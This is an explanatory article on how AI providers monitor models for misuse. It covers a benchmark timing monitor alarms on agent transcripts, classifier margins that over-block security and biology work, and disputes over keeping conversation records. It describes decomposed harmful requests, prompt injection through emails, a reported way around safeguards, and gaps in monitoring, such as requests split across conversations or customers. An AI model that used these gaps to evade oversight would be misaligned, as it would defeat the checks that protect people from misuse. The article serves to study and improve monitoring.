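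The dependence also concentrates false alarms on certain people. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations are about subjects like nursing or computer security. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of the turns in those conversations and none in any others, so its average false alarm rate is still 0.1% per turn. Over 50 turns, only about 1.8% of all harmless conversations set off an alarm, but about 92% of those on the sensitive subjects do. Running scores make this worse by carrying risk forward from earlier turns, as with the nurse whose questions about overdoses eventually set off an alarm.

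### A benchmark for when alarms go off

Recall and false-positive rates don't show when an alarm goes off. Timing matters most for AI agents, which can send emails or change files during a conversation, because nobody can get stolen data back once an agent has sent it. Pramod and colleagues, at Oxford, designed their benchmark to measure alarm timing. It has about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working through requests with tools such as email, web search and a file system.

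The decomposition transcripts are based on 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from an earlier collection called DecomposedHarm, in which each task was already split into a series of requests. Google's Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's messages and made up the results of its tool calls, so no real tool ran. A harder set mixes harmless requests into the harmful series. Other transcripts cover *prompt injection*, in which the malicious instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, rather than from the user.

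For each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues define a *harm window*. It opens at the first message in which the agent commits to something concretely harmful, and closes at the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message example, the agent sends a company's stolen financial data to an outsider. It drafts a deceptive email at message 14, but the window opens only at message 25, when it commits to sending that email. The window closes at message 68, when it sends the data. The median window is much shorter, at 10 messages.

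A monitor gets credit for its timing only if its first flag falls inside the window. Later flags don't count because, in real use, the first one would stop the agent.

### What history adds to a single message

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitors that differed in what they read and what they judged. Most were general-purpose language models with instructions to rate how suspicious something was. These are four of the results on decomposition, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

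| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% |
| Everything so far | The overall intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% |
| Everything so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% |
| Quotes selected from everything so far | The agent's behavior | 0.953 | 93.2% |

The single-message monitor missed 21.6% of harmful transcripts, while the full-history monitor that rates overall intent missed 4.4%. The full-history monitor also had a higher AUC on all nine models that ran both versions. This is good evidence that history helps a monitor that has clear instructions for using it, even though Llama Guard and GradSafe often did worse with more text. Mixing in harmless requests did little damage, lowering recall with Gemma by one to five percentage points.

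An AUC of 0.904 is still surprisingly high for a stateless monitor, since each part of a decomposed request is harmless by itself. The monitor can score this high because it reads the agent's messages, and an agent's action can be harmful by itself even when the request for it isn't. For example, a user might write "send that file to the address I gave you", and the agent's message might describe the file as a list of customers' passwords. In 636 of the 1,059 transcripts with a harm window, the agent committed to something concretely harmful before it reached the final goal, so the monitor had more than one chance to catch it.

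This advantage may not carry over to a chatbot that only answers questions. In the guessing game with the four-digit number, for example, no single reply contains anything a monitor could flag.

The benchmark may also make single messages more revealing than they would be in practice. Gemma wrote the agent's messages with the user's harmful goal in its instructions, so the wording could reflect a purpose that a real agent wouldn't have recognized. To check for this, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 transcripts without the goal, and a monitor that reads the whole history flagged 40 of them instead of 42. But 34 of its 40 first flags were on user messages, which were identical in both versions, so the check is poor evidence about the monitor that reads only the agent's messages.

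For prompt injection, what the monitor rated mattered more than how much history it saw. Every transcript in this test contains a malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. The monitor that rated overall intent reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it, and had an AUC of 0.52, barely above guessing. A monitor given the same history but told to rate the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985.

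All the recall figures allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, only about 0.1% of flagged conversations would be harmful. Pramod and colleagues couldn't lower the limit to 2% for most of the main monitors on Gemma, because those monitors gave their highest score to more than 2% of the harmless transcripts, so even a threshold at that score would flag too many. These monitors might work as the first stage of a cascade, but they are far from accurate enough to block users on their own.

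### Most badly timed alarms are early

The best-timed monitor on Gemma, which rates selected quotes, put its first flag inside the harm window in 49.5% of harmful transcripts. The best result on another model, Qwen3.6, was 53.8%. Both figures are flattering, because Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the test transcripts. When they set the threshold beforehand, using a separate group of harmless transcripts, the 49.5% fell to 37.8%. With thresholds set that way, the first flags on Gemma fell as follows:

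| Monitor | In the window | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotes | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Agent's current message | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Full history, rating the current action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Full history, rating overall intent | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

The monitor that rates overall intent looks worst partly because it also checks the user's messages. It often flags a request before the agent acts on it, one message before the window opens. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its share inside the window rose from 3.8% to 16.1%.

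They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which the rules for placing the window deliberately exclude. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window had opened too late, and only one was on a harmless step. Most early alarms were therefore reasonable suspicions. Because an alarm during preparation can still prevent the harm, unlike a late one, the timing scores understate how useful these monitors could be for prevention. Early alarms are harder to act on, though, because a reviewer who sees only a draft has to guess what the agent would have done with it.

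The scores also depend on uncertain labels. Claude Opus 5 labeled the message where each decomposition window opened, and a second model that labeled 40 of the transcripts chose the same message in only 27. Opening the windows just four messages earlier raised the best shares of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that using one model for all the agent's messages and tool results is a limitation, since monitors may behave differently on real transcripts. They also warn that good results on the benchmark don't show that a monitor could withstand someone trying to evade it. Because each task stays within one transcript, the benchmark doesn't test requests split across separate conversations.

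### Alarms about requests the agent refused

Some alarms concern harm that never happens. To measure these, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something concretely harmful. On most models, monitors that rate the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. At the same thresholds, they flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. Almost all the flags on the altered copies were for something earlier in the conversation rather than for the refusal itself.

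The monitor that rates overall intent did much worse, flagging 82% to 99% of the copies on the nine models where it had a usable threshold. On most models, it gave the refusal message itself an average suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. When an agent refuses because the requests look like fraud, its explanation can register as another sign of fraud.

It is debatable whether these are false alarms. Pramod and colleagues count them as false because the agent does nothing harmful, so the alarm prevents nothing and takes up time that reviewers could have spent on real attacks. But the user did make harmful requests, which Pramod and colleagues concede is a reason for suspicion. A provider deciding whether to close an account would want to know about those requests. The results are a good reason to have separate alarms for stopping an agent and for reviewing an account.

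### Who pays for a wide margin

The safety margin in Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers was "much larger than in any prior launch" when the model came out in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A wide margin lets through only requests that look clearly safe, so it catches more harmful ones. It also limits the damage from small failures, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only low-risk material.

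Much of the burden of false alarms falls on people who work in computer security. The classifiers are meant to block clearly dangerous requests, such as help with ransomware, and high-risk professional work, such as testing a client's defenses by attacking them. Anthropic says they also block "a large fraction" of lower-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic lists debugging as a harmless use that should get through. But after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, the company added a classifier that blocks their technique over 99% of the time and also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

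Anthropic makes each false alarm less harmful by sending most blocked requests to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer whose debugging question triggers the classifier usually still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This is much milder than a refusal or a ban, so it makes sense to tolerate more false alarms.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes intended blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. But if the true figure was close to 5% and one session in 10,000 was harmful, then at most one in 500 of the sessions that triggered them was harmful, and the rest were harmless or ambiguous.

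The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. In August, Anthropic reported that new classifiers had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1. Its safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, according to Anthropic, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

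These figures show that the classifiers have improved, but they don't measure the share of harmless requests that the classifiers block. The 85% covers every biology request that Fable 5 passed to another model, including those that Anthropic meant to block.

Anthropic defends the broad biology classifier by saying that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Even biologists lose little compared with a delay, because they would have had to wait anyway and can meanwhile use Fable 5 for other work. They are worse off than they would be with a narrower margin, but the added protection benefits everyone. Anthropic also has a program that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards on some of its other models once they verify who they are.

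## Keeping the records that monitoring needs

A monitor can compare today's request with last week's only if someone has kept a record of last week's. Many businesses have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the provider discards prompts and replies once it has processed a request. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering such agreements for its most capable models because it wanted to look for misuse across many requests. Banks and other regulated businesses objected. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed systems in which the customer controls the records and automated software reads them.

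### What a provider can't do without records

A provider with zero data retention can still monitor a single conversation, because each request usually includes the history. But the provider cannot link separate conversations. If the player in the guessing game asks for the last two digits in a new conversation, the monitor has no record of the first two.

A log of alarms alone would take up little space and reveal little about the customer, and the provider could count the alarms to find someone who keeps trying blocked requests. But the parts of a decomposed request may never set off an alarm, so the monitor also has to keep some information about messages that looked harmless. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it keeps some record of earlier activity. The provider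 could keep a summary instead of the full text, but a law firm might be just as unwilling to hand over a summary of a client's secrets.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring prompts and replies to be kept for 30 days on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It announced the rule in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is only for approved partners. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

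Anthropic gave examples of attacks that become visible only across many requests. In one, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. This is a weak reason for storing a month of prompts, since a count of blocked requests would probably reveal the attack much sooner. The other examples, espionage by governments and data extortion, are better reasons because each step can look like ordinary work.

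Anthropic later gave another reason for keeping records, the theft of customers' credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time. But an unfamiliar location or a jump in traffic might reveal the theft without anyone storing the prompts.

In June, Anthropic promised that its employees could read a stored conversation only if its systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use tools that prevented copying, and a log they couldn't alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete everything after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. The current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, exempts anything Anthropic's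 automated systems have flagged from the 30-day deletion, which sounds broader.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. After a false alarm, a stranger can therefore read a confidential document, and Anthropic can keep it long after the 30 days are over.

Help Net Security points out that Anthropic never explained why it chose 30 days. A patient attacker can wait out any limit, as with a network detector's timeout. Brown and colleagues' buffer could hold a user's most suspicious messages for months, but a 30-day limit would normally prevent that.

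### Why customers objected

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally understood the security argument but found it hard to add another company that stored their data. They would have to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive material. Many also work under rules about who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal files or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance that the businesses' own staff have.

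Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it. The DeepLearning.AI article cites the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, in which the court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. Not storing data protects customers better than any promise about who may read it.

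Customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service also complained about their data leaving AWS. Anthropic had promised on its June page that retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. But AWS warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", according to Securosis, a security research firm. The only setting that AWS allowed for the two models shared prompts and replies with Anthropic. Securosis thought this destroyed the main reason for using Bedrock, its role as a neutral broker between customers and model makers.

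On June 12, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised customers who had turned on data sharing for a whole account to restore the old setting. When Fable 5.1 came out, AWS no longer required customers to share the records with Anthropic. Instead, AWS kept them itself for up to 30 days, with review by Amazon's staff.

Some organizations stayed away, including the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI models. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company called retention essential but expected it to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

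### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI instead promised on August 19 to keep offering zero data retention, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Its existing checks for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that questions about a company's software in one conversation and its security tools in another could together point to a cyberattack.

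OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the new system, which works like this:

1. Prompts and replies stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
2. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
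3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, but no prompts or replies. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and choose to share some of them with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

OpenAI makes one exception to the rule that its staff don't see content. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and reviews them manually, because US law requires it to report such material.

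The fourth step could be difficult. Either a thief or a bank's own security team testing its defenses could trigger an alert labeled "cyberattack, high severity". OpenAI can't tell which from the label, so the bank may have to reveal confidential records to get a mistaken block lifted.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of large US banks. Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views don't represent the whole market.

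The customer can store the records in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. If they find any, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security staff can collect the report from their storage or feed it into their existing alert software, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The security staff then investigate, and no one at Anthropic reads the conversation.

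On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer can choose just the ones it needs.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
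| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| What reads the content | Automated systems | Automated systems, run by the cloud company on some platforms |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or replies |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity | No content; Anthropic hasn't said whether they learn of the alert |
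| Who investigates | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| Who pays for storage | Not announced | The customer pays its cloud company; Anthropic charges nothing |
| Status in early December 2026 | In testing when last described | Public beta |

Both companies use the term "zero data retention" for arrangements in which the provider doesn't keep the data, even though someone else does.

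### Where things stood in December 2026

OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Neither appeared to be public by early December, so the August preview remains the main description of the system. OpenAI may have extended the tests to more customers without announcing it.

Anthropic's system, which lets business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers, went into public beta on November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The beta covers Anthropic's developer platform, both directly and through AWS, as well as Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft's service was due to be added later. Only eligible organizations can join, and Anthropic hasn't published how many have.

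By then the 30-day rule applied to six models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them by date: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from June 9, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from August 31, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from November 9. Every other Claude model kept its old terms. For customers outside the new program, 30 days is still the minimum.

Until the new system is ready for them, eligible customers are exempt and can use the three Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts through December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will keep all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

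The exemption fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that retention is essential, because for months the company has let selected customers use its most capable public models without it. A thief who stole an exempt bank's key would also be exempt, and stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping records. Anthropic may consider the bank itself unlikely to attack anyone, and its real-time classifiers still check the bank's requests.

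### Software that reads what people can't

The DeepLearning.AI article distinguishes between data that a company's employees can't see and data that its systems can't see. A program that looks for patterns has to decrypt and read the records, wherever they are. The customer therefore has to trust the program, even if they don't fully trust the people who wrote it.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, discusses technologies that could make this trust easier. In *confidential computing*, a processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrators can't read. *Remote attestation* lets the customer check which program is running there. The processor signs a digital fingerprint of the program, and the customer's system releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of an approved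 version. The program can then read the records and send out only an alert.

Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Every change to the monitor changes its fingerprint. If customers have to approve each version, they may be slow to get protection against a new kind of attack. If the provider can approve new versions itself, the customer has to trust the provider again. A customer would also need to inspect the program to be sure it sends only alerts, but a provider may not want to reveal how its detection works.

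Neither company has confirmed that its system uses these technologies. Gogia thinks this kind of monitoring is entirely feasible because security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation. The hard part, in Gogia's view, is verifying it. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to identify attacks as of August.

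### Whether customers can review their own alerts

A customer is often the best reviewer of its own alerts. Its security staff know whether an employee has changed jobs or someone scheduled a test of the company's defenses. They also have good reason to act on alerts about a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that has broken into an internal database, because their own company is the victim.

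Customers have less reason to act on an alert when the victim is someone else. A company that sells an app built on Claude may lose revenue if it bans its own users. If the customer is the attacker, as with the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to Alibaba, the alert only warns the attacker. Checking customers before they join should prevent many of these cases, but not all.

OpenAI's design looks safer here, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it if the customer doesn't. Anthropic says its alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". Its announcement doesn't explain what happens if they ignore an alert. Anthropic's classifiers can still block individual requests, but they may have missed the pattern that caused the alert.

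Reviewing alerts also takes staff. Suppose a bank's employees have 100,000 conversations a week with a model, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of them. At half an hour each, the 50 false alarms would take a trained person 25 hours a week to review. With a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewing them would take 500 hours a week, or more than twelve full-time jobs. If one conversation in a million is harmful, the bank would see at most about one real alert every ten weeks, among 500 false ones even at the 0.05% rate. Axelsson's warning that people stop checking alarms that are nearly always false would apply here.

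Storage costs much less than staff. Suppose each of those conversations has 100 turns of 200 tokens, and the log keeps every request in full, including the repeated history. Each conversation takes about 4 megabytes, and 30 days of conversations take about 1.7 terabytes. At 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, the bank would pay about $43 a month, plus its cloud provider's charges for reading, writing and moving the data.

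When records are divided among customers, someone who uses keys stolen from three companies leaves part of the evidence with each, and no single customer can piece it all together. Neither provider has explained whether its software can compare records that belong to different customers. It is hard to see how Anthropic could connect Bedrock traffic to activity on its own platform, because AWS runs the monitoring on Bedrock and keeps the data.

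The announcements also leave out what happens if the customer's storage fails or the customer withdraws its key. The model could stop answering until the monitor can read the records again, or it could keep answering without the monitor. A bank that depends on the model would probably want it to keep answering, even unmonitored.

### The number that would settle the argument

Anthropic began keeping 30 days of records for these customers in June, but it doesn't seem to have published how many harmful cases it has found using them that checks on single requests had missed. OpenAI hasn't published such a figure from its tests either. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether the extra detection justifies the loss of confidentiality.

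The public evidence consists of individual cases. Pogorelec cites one from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation that targeted about 50 organizations. In it, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case is good evidence that misuse can extend over many sessions, but weaker evidence for the 30-day rule, because single-request checks might have caught some of the same activity.

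Anthropic could test whether longer records help by running both kinds of monitor on the same retained traffic, having people check the alerts, and counting the real cases found only with the longer record. It could repeat the count with records of one day, one week and 30 days to see how much the extra time adds. It would also need to count false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every busy account would also catch more real cases.

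The new system may make the monitor's accuracy harder to measure. Customers' staff will learn which alerts were real, but Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations to check. Unless customers report back, Anthropic won't even know what share of the alerts were real. It has also promised not to train its classifiers on this data, so it can't use the false alarms to correct them.
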